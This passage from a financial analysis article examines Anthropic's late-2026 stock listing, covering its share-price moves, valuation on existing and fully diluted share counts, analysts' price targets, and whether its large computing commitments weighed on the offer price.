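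The high share price also made Anthropic safer by reducing the revenue it needs to pay its bills. If it signed no new contracts and kept its other cash costs steady, it would now need an average of about $66 billion a year through 2030, compared with $74 billion if it had sold only the planned shares at the bottom of the price range.

More than a fifth of the new money came from companies that profit from Anthropic's spending. Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD, Nvidia, Micron and TSMC, which supply computing capacity, chips or chip components, bought their shares privately. They have reasons to support Anthropic that ordinary investors don't, so the $91.6 billion it raised in the public offering is better evidence of demand for the shares.

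### The first two weeks of trading

The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and fell to around $97 within half an hour. They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that major US indexes reached seven-month lows on worries about AI.

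The company's value depends on which shares are counted. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* gave $1.27 trillion at midday on November 19, less than the $1.5 trillion in the headlines, even though the share price had risen from $83 to $96. The lower figure counts only existing shares, roughly 13.2 billion. The higher one is "fully diluted", meaning it also counts shares that employees and others may receive later, for a total of about 18 billion. The table uses both share counts.

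| Date (2026) | Share price | Value of existing shares ($ trillion) | Fully diluted value ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Close reported on December 3 | $119.68 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

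On November 24, Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed below their $83 offer price for the first time (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens* (Sunil, 2026) linked the fall to general worries about AI companies' valuations and infrastructure spending. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had also missed a rally in AI shares the day before. *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported that the cause was not immediately clear.

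The shares recovered even faster. On November 30, they rose about 16% amid speculation that Anthropic would announce a discovery about encryption, according to *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), AiSeek's automated summary of press reports. On December 3, they reached a record $123.18 during trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gave the latest close as $119.68, 44% above the offer price.

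Between November 24 and December 3, the value of Anthropic's existing shares rose by about $500 billion. Anthropic published no new total for its commitments in that time, so news about the gap is unlikely to explain the rise.

### What the analysts said

Most of the first analysts to cover the shares recommended buying them. Melius set the highest target price, $155, according to 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元*. 中财网's *华尔街力挺AI黑马Anthropic 目标价150美元* (2026) reported Needham's target of $150. Canaccord also rated the shares a buy, according to 新浪财经's *Canaccord首次覆盖Anthropic给予“买入”评级* (2026), and Citizens rated them "outperform" with a target of $125, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026).

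| Firm | Price target | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Melius | $155 | Long-term profit of more than $5 a share |
| Needham | $150 | AI could capture a tenth of the $56 trillion the world spends on labour |
| Canaccord | $135 | Companies will pay for AI from their staff budgets as well as their software budgets |
| Citizens | $125 | Stable leadership, and models that run on four makes of chip |
| New Street | $105 | Revenue of more than $500 billion in 2030 |

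Canaccord called Anthropic's huge infrastructure commitments a major risk but still recommended the shares. Melius listed the company's flexible pool of compute as an advantage, though Anthropic must pay for most of it even if it goes unused.

Melius's forecast also shows how much growth the highest targets assume. With 18 billion shares, a profit of $5 a share is $90 billion a year. Melius expects operating profit to exceed 30% of revenue. At exactly 30%, an operating profit of $90 billion would require $300 billion in annual revenue, nearly four times Anthropic's October pace. Earning $90 billion after tax would require even more revenue.

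On December 1, MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that Baird had also recommended the shares, with a target 13% above their price at the time. Baird's analyst, Rob Oliver, thought investors had become "too bearish" about AI.

None of these six firms is among the 22 banks that Anthropic named as managers of the offering, so they are more independent than Goldman Sachs, though they may still hope for business from Anthropic later. Banks that manage a listing usually wait about 25 days before publishing research on it, so most reports from the 22 banks were still to come.

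### Did the commitments lower the price?

A high share price doesn't show that Anthropic can afford its commitments. Suppose investors think it has an 80% chance of being worth $2.2 trillion and a 20% chance of going bankrupt because it can't pay for its compute. On average, the company would be worth $1.76 trillion, close to its fully diluted value at the end of the first day. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they may accept a considerable risk of bankruptcy for a chance at a large gain.

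The first day's price also depended on a small part of the company, because the public offering was less than a tenth of the existing shares. Anthropic was the first major developer of leading AI models to list, so investors who wanted to own such a company had few alternatives. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI plans to list in 2027, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's order book supports the claim.

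Investors paid less for each dollar of revenue than Anthropic's backers had expected. A price of $2 trillion would have been 31 times July's annualized revenue, but the $1.5 trillion price was about 19 times October's. The computing commitments may have contributed to this drop of about 40% in the multiple, because their published total had risen sharply since September.

Slower growth explains the offer price at least as well as the gap does. Annualized revenue grew sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, then about 25% in the next three. AI shares were also falling, and banks usually set an offer price somewhat below what they expect the shares to trade at. Anthropic disclosed its $895.4 billion total, slower growth and lower margin in the same amendment, so it's impossible to separate their effects on the offer price.

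By December 3, Anthropic's fully diluted value was above $2 trillion, and the company was not known to have reduced its computing commitments. The commitments don't seem to have prevented that valuation, though the shares might have been worth more without them.

Anthropic's next results could give better evidence. If revenue and margins matched forecasts but computing commitments rose much more than expected, a sharp fall in the shares that day would suggest investors were worried about the commitments. OpenAI's listing could be a rougher comparison, because the two companies sell similar products but have different contracts and finances.

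The interest rate on a large Anthropic bond with no guarantee from Broadcom or anyone else would be more informative. Bondholders aren't paid more if Anthropic's value doubles, so they would care mainly about whether it can pay its bills. The nearest evidence so far is that lenders to its second chip vehicle wanted a higher return, but Broadcom covers part of their risk.
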